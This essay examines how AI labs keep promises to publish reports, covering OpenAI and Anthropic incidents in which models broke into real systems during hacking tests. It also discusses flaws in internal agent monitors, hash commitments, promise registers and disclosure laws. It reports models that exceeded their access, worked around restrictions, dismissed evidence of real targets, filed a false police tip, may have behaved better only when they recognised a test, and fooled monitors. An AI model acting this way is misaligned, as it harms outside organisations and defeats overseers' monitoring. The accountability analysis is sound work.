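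Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sound safety reason, as well as a commercial one, for redacting some of the material. A list of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research would show competitors which problems to work on, and a faster race is one of the dangers the policy is meant to address. The reason is less convincing for a summary figure, such as the overall rate of algorithmic progress, which needn't reveal how Anthropic achieved it. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

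The redactions are also broader than in the company's earlier reports. For its pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In November METR again saw the evidence, but this time Anthropic redacted METR's own work. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

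Bot Mutiny reports two further limits on METR's independence. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion. During discussions with Anthropic, one member of METR's team was offered a job there and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, which makes its agreement with Anthropic on other points more credible.

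### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind publishes a comparable periodic report on models used internally. Both publish cards for models they release, but a model used only internally may never get one. In an August article about the gap in Anthropic's filters, The Next Web said that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

The closest equivalent came from outside the companies, when METR ran a pilot assessment in early 2026 of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March and focused on the risk that agents might operate without the company's knowledge or permission. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says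 it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

These assessments may be more probing than a company's report on itself. But neither is part of a published schedule like Anthropic's, so outsiders don't know when to expect the next one.

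## Reports promised after incidents in testing

Labs also promise reports when something goes wrong, often before they know what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken into real systems outside the test environment during tests of hacking ability. Each company published a first notice within days of discovering the problem and a much longer report five or six weeks later.

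### OpenAI's two accounts

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It called its findings preliminary and said it would share more once its investigation was complete. In a version of the same page from 29 July or later, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", but that sentence is no longer on the page.

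The report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the first notice. That fits the ordinary meaning of "the coming weeks". OpenAI had also presented some findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Fortune (2026), the report is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident the same day.

In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In the full report, OpenAI dates that discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and describes several earlier signs. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated this alert as the main news. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI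 took a compromised server offline, but it resumed the tests two days later, just before the events that led to the break-in. The company acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A reader of the July notice would have thought that OpenAI's monitoring had worked much better than it had. The notice wasn't false, though. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the models' activity in early July, and they may not have connected the earlier alerts to the break-in by the 21st.

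OpenAI also disclosed more over time about who was affected. At first it named only Hugging Face, which had already identified itself publicly. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. Axios reports that the August document mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service, still unnamed. In its 28 July update, OpenAI also explained that the "pre-release model" in the first notice was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

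METR and Redwood's analysis is long but covers only the events of 7 to 13 July, as OpenAI requested, so it mostly leaves out the missed warnings in May and June. The public depends on OpenAI for an account of those warnings, though the company had little reason to invent facts that embarrassed it. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of the analysis, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their analysis quotes the models' reasoning, while OpenAI's own report includes almost none of it.

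### Anthropic revises its explanation

Anthropic's first notice, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company started searching its test records on 23 July, found the incidents the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept the matter quiet for some time, and it deserves credit for publishing within a week.

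Anthropic's explanation was less reliable. The company wrote that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise.

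By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, it concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It wrote that in July it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had based them only on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

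Anthropic also withdrew some of its earlier reassurance. In July it had reported that its newest model stopped attacking after identifying the target as real, and had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. For the September report, researchers reran the model from various points in the record, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

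A fourth incident occurred in January. The July search had missed some of the relevant transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), and Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

That result is fairly reassuring, because the scan found the four known incidents again. However, Anthropic also tested a separate set of new monitors and found that they would have missed the incident it considers most worrying, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A search that relies on AI reviewers could miss an unknown incident for the same reason.

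| | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic, 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2 days after detection | 36 days after the notice | 7 days after the search began | 41 days after the notice |
| Records examined | No figure | Activity from 8 May to July | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Causes given | A software flaw and models fixated on the test | Also failed safeguards and a tendency to cheat on tests | Mistaken internet access | Also biased reasoning and recklessness |
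| Affected organisations named | Hugging Face | Also Modal Labs, whose customer was affected | None of the three | None in the summary |
| Changes | Stricter controls on testing | A plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response | More monitoring and vendor checks | Also new tests before release and rules for outside testers |

Both companies investigated for about the same time, and both ended with a less flattering account than they had started with. This doesn't show that either was dishonest in July, because a company that publishes quickly will know less. Waiting until September to say anything would have been worse. But Anthropic could have announced the incidents on 30 July without offering an opinion on whether its model was to blame. The notice also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, which was premature.

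Anthropic did set a deadline for one smaller promise. In the July notice, it said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of one incident "within the next week", which means by 6 August. The September report includes the transcript. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic had released it earlier. If not, it was 34 days late.

### The letters from Congress

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a group of members of Congress in writing to Anthropic to ask about the incidents. The company replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions.

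Casar's most important unanswered question was how many times in the past year a model that Anthropic uses internally had acted outside the limits set for it, and whether the company had told anyone. He also objected that Anthropic had not said which models and what period the 141,006 test runs covered, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, or when staff must report an incident to management and the government. Nor had it confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones.

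It could not have confirmed that, because there was a fourth. Anthropic says only that it found the missing transcripts in August, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew about them when it answered Congress on the 24th. If it did, it should have told the members that its count might be wrong.

Casar noted that OpenAI had quarantined the research model, postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and published a full technical report. He asked whether Anthropic would publish a report of comparable depth, along with METR's complete findings, and by what date. He set a 15 September deadline for answers.

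The September assessment came out six days before that deadline. It corrected the number of incidents, gave the results of experiments that Anthropic had only mentioned in its reply, and included one of the transcripts. It is unconfirmed whether the company also answered Casar's remaining questions by letter.

### Has METR's review appeared?

A search on 6 December 2026 found no METR report on Anthropic's incidents. In July Anthropic had said it was "in dialogue" with METR about a review, and at the end of August the review was still only planned. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement covering all four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR.

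The agreement's initial term is eight weeks, which would have ended by early November if work began on signing. But both sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic said it meant to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. The announcement gives no publication date, so the review is not strictly late.

This review is separate from METR's other work. Neither the risk-report review by Jurkovic and colleagues nor METR's acceleration study is an investigation of the incidents, and Anthropic's October promise about METR's risk assessments was a general one.

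OpenAI's arrangement was narrower and much faster than Anthropic's. On 29 July OpenAI said that METR and Redwood would publish their findings, their terms and the scope of their work, and they did four weeks later. Anthropic has given METR far more time and access, which should let it examine whether staff overlooked warnings, a subject OpenAI largely excluded from its reviewers' scope. The drawback is that, more than four months after the first notice, the public has only Anthropic's account of why its models behaved as they did.

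On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic left this incident out of its September report and promised a separate assessment, but gave no date. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes findings from both organisations, so Anthropic seems to have delivered the assessment within about seven weeks. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. If only Anthropic had reported, readers would probably have heard only one of these explanations.

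### The October report and the false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

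Anthropic considered these cases minor, so they are consistent with the September finding that there were no other incidents of "similar or worse severity". But a phrase like that can leave out a lot, and a reader of the September report might have assumed that the company had no more incidents to disclose.

In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

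The police are right that two months is too long. Anthropic may have taken most of that time to find the tip, in which case it needs better monitoring, or it may have found the tip early and waited, in which case it needs a deadline for telling the people affected. In July it had contacted the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents, so it can act quickly once it finds a problem. An incident report should state when the lab discovered the problem and when it notified each affected party.

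In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The October report may be an early result of that process. The most useful criterion would be a fixed number of days within which Anthropic must notify outsiders.

### What prompted the disclosures

Outside events led to some of these reports. Hugging Face had published its account before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent once it found out. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

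Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure. By then, one of the incidents it found had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the one from January for longer. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. That may be too strong, but the company had not found them in its ordinary work. Preparing for METR's review then led Anthropic to the fourth incident, so the outside review added to the disclosure before METR published anything.

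Information may also have travelled through a shared contractor, Irregular, which had built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. The timing suggests Anthropic's notice prompted Irregular to check its work for other customers, though it might already have been checking because of the news about Hugging Face.

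The evidence that Congress made a difference is weaker. Anthropic was already arranging the METR review before the first letter. Before the second letter, it had described its experiments to Congress and promised to share more within weeks. It could hardly have done the September analysis in the seven days after Casar's follow-up. The letters may still have affected when Anthropic published and how much it included. The October report covers internal use, which was the subject of the question Casar had stressed most. But Anthropic had been searching its records since July and might have found and published those cases without the letters.

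## Technical and institutional ways to make a promise checkable

Outsiders shouldn't have to depend on an accident like the Hugging Face break-in to learn whether a lab has kept a promise. When a lab makes a promise, it can also make checking easier, and some ways of doing so take almost no effort.

### How a hash commitment works

The easiest method is a hash commitment, in which the lab publishes a code computed from a text now and reveals the text later, so that readers can check that it has not changed. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code.

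Suppose a lab has an interim report, m, that it can't publish yet.

1. The lab picks a long random number, r, and keeps it secret along with m.
2. It computes h = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes h.
3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes m and r.
4. Anyone can now compute H(m, r) and compare the result with h. If they match, m is the text to which the lab committed itself.

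Such a commitment must be *hiding*, meaning outsiders can't learn anything about m from h, and *binding*, meaning the lab can't find a different text that fits the same h.

The random number r keeps outsiders from working out m from the hash. If m is the sentence "Partners found 3,050 serious flaws and fixed 412", and the lab publishes a hash of m computed without r, an outsider who guesses the wording can try every pair of numbers up to 10,000. That makes about 50 million sentences, and a computer testing a million hashes a second would find the right one in under a minute. If r is 256 bits long, the outsider would have to combine each guess with about 10^77 possible random numbers, which is infeasible.

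Suppose that by September the lab is embarrassed by the 412 and wants to change it to 1,412. To do so without being detected, it needs a new random number that makes the altered sentence produce the old h. With SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses, finding one would take around 2^512 attempts. A lab that planned to cheat from the start could prepare two texts with the same code, which is easier but still takes about 2^256 attempts.

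A lab can accidentally lose this protection by joining m and r without marking where m ends. For example, "fixed 41" followed by a random number that begins with 2 is the same string as "fixed 412" followed by the rest of that number, so the same h matches both claims. Giving r a fixed length or using a structured file format prevents this.

### Glasswing's hashes

Anthropic published hashes when it launched Project Glasswing and referred readers to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) for them. The disclosure ledger now lists thousands of hashes.

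Each hash in the ledger covers a file in a standard format. According to Anthropic, the file contains the project, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it, and its severity ratings at the time. It also contains a second hash, of the program that demonstrates the attack. This lets Anthropic publish the description while keeping the program private, and still show later that it had the program when it made the ledger entry.

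Anthropic's list of the file's contents includes no random number. The flaws are probably well hidden even so, because an outsider would have to guess a long technical description word for word. Each finding also has an identifier with eight random-looking characters, which makes guessing harder. But Anthropic records unknown fields as empty, so some files may be much shorter than others and easier to guess. Adding a random number would fix this without any drawback. It would be essential for a short statement, such as a count of fixed flaws, because an outsider could easily guess the contents.

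Once the disclosure period ends, a reader can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If an outside firm has since changed its severity rating, the public page shows the new rating, marked as revised, and the file keeps the old one.

Anthropic says it never removes a hash from its ledger. If it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash and the date stay there with a line through them. If it withdraws a finding after revealing it, the details normally stay public with the date and, where recorded, the reason. In some cases Anthropic cancels the publication itself, taking down the report and the file but keeping the hash and identifiers. If it edits a finding's details, it adds a new entry with a new hash and marks the old entry as withdrawn.

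### What a hash can't show

A matching hash shows that a text existed when the hash became public and that nobody has altered it since. That date is only as reliable as the record of the hash's publication. Anthropic warns that the commitment dates in the ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove when a hash appeared, an outsider needs a saved copy of the page.

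This could matter when two parties claim the same discovery. Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, a security company, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. A hash could show whether Anthropic already knew of such a flaw, but only if someone independent of Anthropic recorded the hash's date.

A hash does not show that the hashed text is true, since a false alarm can be hashed as easily as a real finding. It also does not show that the ledger is complete. Every entry could be correct and the ledger could still omit the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products.

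Finally, a lab that publishes a hash can still choose never to reveal the text. A dishonest lab could publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes is a good defence because readers can count the entries that are never revealed. However, if Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate or withdraws it before revealing it, the text stays secret. More than a quarter of the 7,349 entries are marked as duplicates or withdrawn, though some were already public when they got that label. Anthropic could safely reveal a secret duplicate once the matching flaw is public, and outsiders could then confirm that the two were the same.

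For everything else, the date of the reveal depends on policy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the shorter deadlines that begin in 2027 and lists exceptions to them. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target falls to seven days. Anthropic may also adjust a deadline in "extenuating circumstances", and will give its reasons "as appropriate". Each exception is sensible, but together they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular reveal is late. Garrity made the same complaint about the old policy in June, when 168 findings were within 30 days of their deadline.

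For promised reports, a hash is most useful for detecting later changes, such as an adjusted figure, though it cannot show that the original figure was right. Labs could use hashes more than they do. A lab that publishes a redacted report could add a hash of the full version, so that a court or historian who later obtains that version can check whether it is the original. Hashing each chapter separately, with its own random number, would let the lab show a regulator one chapter and prove it is unchanged without revealing the rest. The expense is trivial, but the lab must keep the random numbers safe, because without them it cannot prove that a chapter matches its hash.

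### A register of promises

Somebody has to keep a public list of what the lab promised and when it is due, because a hash can't show that a report is overdue. An entry for Project Glasswing might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise made | 7 April 2026, in the launch announcement |
| Due | 6 July 2026 |
| Scope | Lessons learned, flaws fixed, improvements made |
| Permitted omissions | Whatever Anthropic cannot disclose |
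| Responsible person | None named |
| Report | Not identified (candidates: 22 May update, 6 October survey) |
| Reason for delay and new date | None recorded |

Anthropic could have completed the last three rows in five minutes.

The idea of a responsible person comes from medicine. Every clinical trial covered by the US reporting law has a "responsible party", according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. This is usually the sponsor, the organisation that starts and takes responsibility for the trial, but the sponsor can pass the role to the lead researcher. AI labs need something similar because the people who wrote a launch announcement may be working on another product by the time the report is due.

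A register that lists only promises exposes labs that make precise ones and misses labs that make none, so labs may respond by promising less. The best remedy is to list restricted programs as well as promises. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber would then appear with "no date given" in the deadline column, which looks worse than a report that is two weeks late. An outside body should keep the list, or at least a copy, because a lab has a strong incentive to omit embarrassing entries.

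### The clinical-trial precedent

American medicine has tried a register with due dates on a large scale. A 2007 law requires sponsors of certain drug and medical device trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last participant's final measurement for the trial's main outcomes. Clear rules about which trials the law covers took effect a decade later, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

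In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (The Lancet, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre at Oxford checked whether sponsors had posted trial results as the law required. They downloaded the whole register, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019, and used its own data to identify the 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523.

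Later counts look much the same. The second row below is from *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, a follow-up by DeVito and Goldacre. The third is from *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007*, a conference poster by Long and Fox, two employees of a pharmaceutical consultancy. The last is from *Update on Enforcing Reporting Requirements for Clinical Trials* (2024), in Worst Pills, Best Pills News.

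| Data from | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| Autumn 2022 | 13,914 | 41.5% | 73.5% |
| February 2024 | 20,855 | No figure | 77.4% |

The steady rise in the last column isn't necessarily an improvement. In 2019 no trial on the list had been due for more than 20 months, whereas by 2024 some sponsors had had six years to catch up. The share on time, which is a fairer measure, has hardly moved.

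Due dates evidently influence when sponsors post clinical trial results, even though many sponsors miss them. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors posted results much faster as the deadline approached, most clearly among companies, and that the median trial was only 59 days late. Once a company had missed the deadline, however, it was less likely than other sponsors to post at all. A register for AI labs should therefore trigger some action the day after a report is due, because a late report may never appear.

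A warning letter seems to be enough to get most clinical trial sponsors to report missing information. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the reporting law, sometimes warns a sponsor privately before it takes formal action. CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* (2021) describes research on 58 of these warnings, which the researchers had to obtain through freedom-of-information requests. About 90% of the recipients supplied the missing information, and the median time to post results was three weeks. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond less well, but this response was far better than the general reporting record.

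The FDA has sent few formal notices. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 warnings between 2013 and the spring of 2026, while FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on formal notices lists only eight notices and no fines. Long and Fox found that on-time reporting rose slightly, from 40.7% to 42.3%, after the first formal notice in April 2021. Their yearly figure for 2022 fell to 37.5%, so the increase may not have lasted.

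In March 2026 the FDA (2026) tried a gentler approach on a larger scale, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It said that 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the law had no reported results. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency did not disclose the period it had examined, so the figure can't go in the table with the others. The number of sponsors that responded is unconfirmed.

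### Who watches the register

Outsiders have done much of the work that the FDA did not do. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* describes a public website, run by DeVito and Goldacre's group at Oxford, that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. The site lists a trial as overdue only after 30 days past the one-year legal deadline, to allow time for processing.

Building the site was harder than it should have been. The operators of ClinicalTrials.gov know which trials the law covers but don't publish the list, so the institute has to infer it from other data. Sponsors can also get a certificate that extends their deadline, but the register doesn't show which kind of extension a trial got, so the institute assumes the maximum of two years. Some sponsors submit results and then cancel the submission before the quality check is complete, so the institute had to create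 a separate category for these cases.

The certificates are the closest thing in medicine to a recorded reason for delay, but DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors made a third of their requests after the results were due, typically 72 days late. A register for AI labs should accept a reason for delay only before the deadline, and publish it.

The law's rule for setting deadlines is worth copying exactly. DeVito and colleagues explain that a sponsor is responsible for its own entries, and that its deadline is calculated from the dates it has entered, even if they are wrong or out of date. A sponsor therefore can't use its own neglected entry as an excuse for missing the deadline. If an AI lab wrote that a pilot would end in September, its report would be due a set time after September unless it had corrected the entry first.

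It is less clear how much public naming achieves by itself. UAEM, a campaign group for access to medicines, used the tracker to press sponsors with poor records. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months. Some improved noticeably and others got worse. The analysis had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the campaign caused this small rise.

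A legal duty to report probably helps, even with almost no enforcement. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% in other research on trials under a legal or funder's mandate. The two groups differ in other ways, though, because the law mainly covers drugs and devices, and well-staffed companies run many of those trials.

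Larger trial sponsors meet the deadline much more often, which is encouraging for applying the idea to AI labs. In DeVito and Goldacre's data, sponsors with the fewest registered trials met it 19.4% of the time and those with the most 66.5%. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, suggests that large companies do better because they have departments for this kind of work. The leading AI labs are also large, and their restricted programs number only in the dozens, so one person working part-time could check every due date and write to each lab that missed one.

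A register can still fail to check what a report contains. Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* points out that the European Union's register does not automatically check what sponsors upload, and that some of the posted results were redacted. A study of that register counted a trial as compliant if two of the 24 required items were present. ClinicalTrials.gov does better because staff check submissions and sponsors must fill in standard tables. If an AI register recorded only whether a document had appeared, a lab could satisfy it by posting generalities on time. The register should also list the figures that the lab promised and mark each one as given, missing or withheld.

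A register can show whether a report appeared and whether it was on time. If the register also lists the figures the lab promised, it can show whether the report included them, but not whether they are right.

### Outside reviewers

Someone outside the lab has to see the evidence to check whether the figures are right. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a reviewer with the full text can find faults that readers of the public version would miss. The value of such a review depends largely on terms the lab and the reviewer agree on beforehand.

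The reviewer should decide what to examine, or at least publish the limits the lab set, as METR and Redwood did for the Hugging Face break-in. The lab should be able to remove only certain kinds of information, such as a working attack or a partner's name, and the reviewer should be free to say that a removal was unjustified. Announcing a publication date at the start also helps. Anthropic did not do this for METR's review of its incidents.

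The reviewer should also be able to search for evidence the lab left out. Such searches are expensive, and few organisations have staff who can do them. A lab can also replace a critical reviewer before the next review. Reviewers would depend less on the lab if someone else had to choose them and a common fund paid them, though a lab that controls the data will always have some influence.

A lab can publish disagreements about its findings while keeping the evidence private. Anthropic's ledger shows Claude's severity rating for a flaw next to the outside firm's rating, often months before the public may know which program has the flaw. Readers can see how much the two ratings differ without learning anything that would help an attacker. However, Anthropic chose the firms and publishes their ratings itself, so this is a weaker check than a review the firms publish themselves.

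The users of a restricted program can also review it, if the lab lets them talk. A lab can avoid much scrutiny through confidentiality terms alone. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that Anthropic dropped its secrecy rule for Glasswing partners after critics objected that the rule left smaller organisations exposed.

A reviewer such as METR could also publish the hash of the file it read, so that the lab could not later attach METR's approval to a different version. This would be particularly useful when a lab revises its report in response to the review, as Anthropic planned to do with its February report.

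### Version histories

Labs edit their pages, usually for innocent reasons, and these edits can remove a promise. OpenAI's promise of a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in disappeared this way.

A lab can let readers check its edits by keeping every version of a report online with a dated list of changes. Anthropic does this fairly well for the ledger. If it publishes the wrong identifier for a security advisory, it leaves the error visible with a line through it. If it publishes the wrong patch date, it keeps that date in the text of a correction. It also lists changes that would otherwise confuse readers, such as a switch from Pacific Time to universal time that moved some dates by a day.

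The list is less helpful about larger changes. It doesn't show how far the dashboard's totals fell in November when Anthropic stopped counting duplicates, so only readers who had saved the October version could work that out. Each edition of the dashboard has a revision number and a checksum, which is a hash of all the data behind it. Someone who wrote down the October checksum could use it to prove that a saved copy of the October data was genuine.

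Independent copies are better still, because the lab can't edit them. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the trial register at least 15 times a month for a year and a half. This let them show that reporting had stopped improving in the summer of 2018, which a single download could not have shown. They also published their data and code. An archive of AI labs' announcements would be far smaller, and a volunteer could run it.

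Version histories show whether a lab corrected its report, and they preserve the evidence for judging dates and coverage. They don't make a lab publish. A lab can also evade them by making promises in places that aren't archived, as Google did when it promised a Gemini report in an email to a journalist.

### Making release wait for the report

Under the methods described so far, a lab can still publish nothing and accept the embarrassment. A lab can make a stronger commitment by promising not to widen access until it publishes the report, as OpenAI did on a small scale with Deep Research.

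A promise to report before admitting new partners could have settled the argument about Glasswing. If Anthropic had made that promise in April, it would have had to decide by 2 June, when it announced about 150 more organisations, whether the May update was the promised report. It would also have had a commercial reason to finish the report, because it planned to charge for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

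Researchers have proposed a similar form of pressure for clinical trials, according to CenterWatch. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, could warn grant holders that it may withhold future funding until they post their results. Grant holders are much less likely to ignore such a warning than a reminder.

Delaying a release until the report is finished can also harm people outside the lab. Each week of delay in June would have left suppliers of power, water and healthcare without a tool that attackers might soon have in some form. A good version of the promise would allow an exception for urgent defensive use, provided that the lab recorded it and gave the reason the same day. Delaying a consumer product such as Deep Research puts nobody in danger, so there is little need for exceptions.

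Labs can also get around such a promise by calling a wide release a "preview", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or by replacing the model. By August 2026 Anthropic was offering defenders Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and a promise that named only the older model would not have covered it. The promise should therefore cover successors and define wider access by the number or type of users.

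If a lab must publish a report before it can widen access, the easiest way around the rule is to publish a thin one. A lab that is impatient to launch will publish whatever meets the condition, which may be a page of reassurance instead of information. The lab should therefore say in advance which figures the report must contain before access can widen, and someone outside the lab should confirm that the report includes them.

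## Laws that can compel reports or penalise false ones

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers to report on the dangers of their most advanced models. These laws mainly require labs to provide documents when they release a model and to report certain accidents to officials. None requires a public report on how a pilot or restricted program turned out.

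| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, in some cases |
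| What officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Which officials | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadlines | Model report by release, incidents within 15 days | Model report by release, incidents within 72 hours | Model report by release, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
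| Permitted omissions | Trade secrets and security matters, with reasons | Unconfirmed, probably similar | Sensitive details, in the public summaries |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

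### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties, and all the fines, apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Labs seldom disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model exceeds the computing threshold.

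A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough.

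These rules would have settled some earlier arguments about when reports were due. Google explained the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, but SB 53 has no exception for experiments or previews. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a bank access so it can search its own systems for flaws therefore counts as deployment, while giving access to hired red-teamers does not.

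The definition covers most restricted programs. Several Project Glasswing launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April 2026. If the model was above the computing threshold and those partners were mainly using it rather than testing it, the card was late under SB 53. Anthropic could argue that the early access was an evaluation, and outsiders know too little about those weeks to rule that out.

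SB 53 doesn't require a follow-up report, though. The transparency report is due at launch, before a program has any results. The developer has no duty to follow up six months later, so a lab could meet every deadline in the law without publishing what its partners found.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The public can't obtain them because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. A company that carried out no assessment would have nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

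A voluntary promise becomes a duty under SB 53 if the lab puts it in the framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic's schedule of risk reports would be binding if it is part of the company's framework, but this is unconfirmed. The Glasswing promise was in a launch announcement, so breaking it would not violate SB 53.

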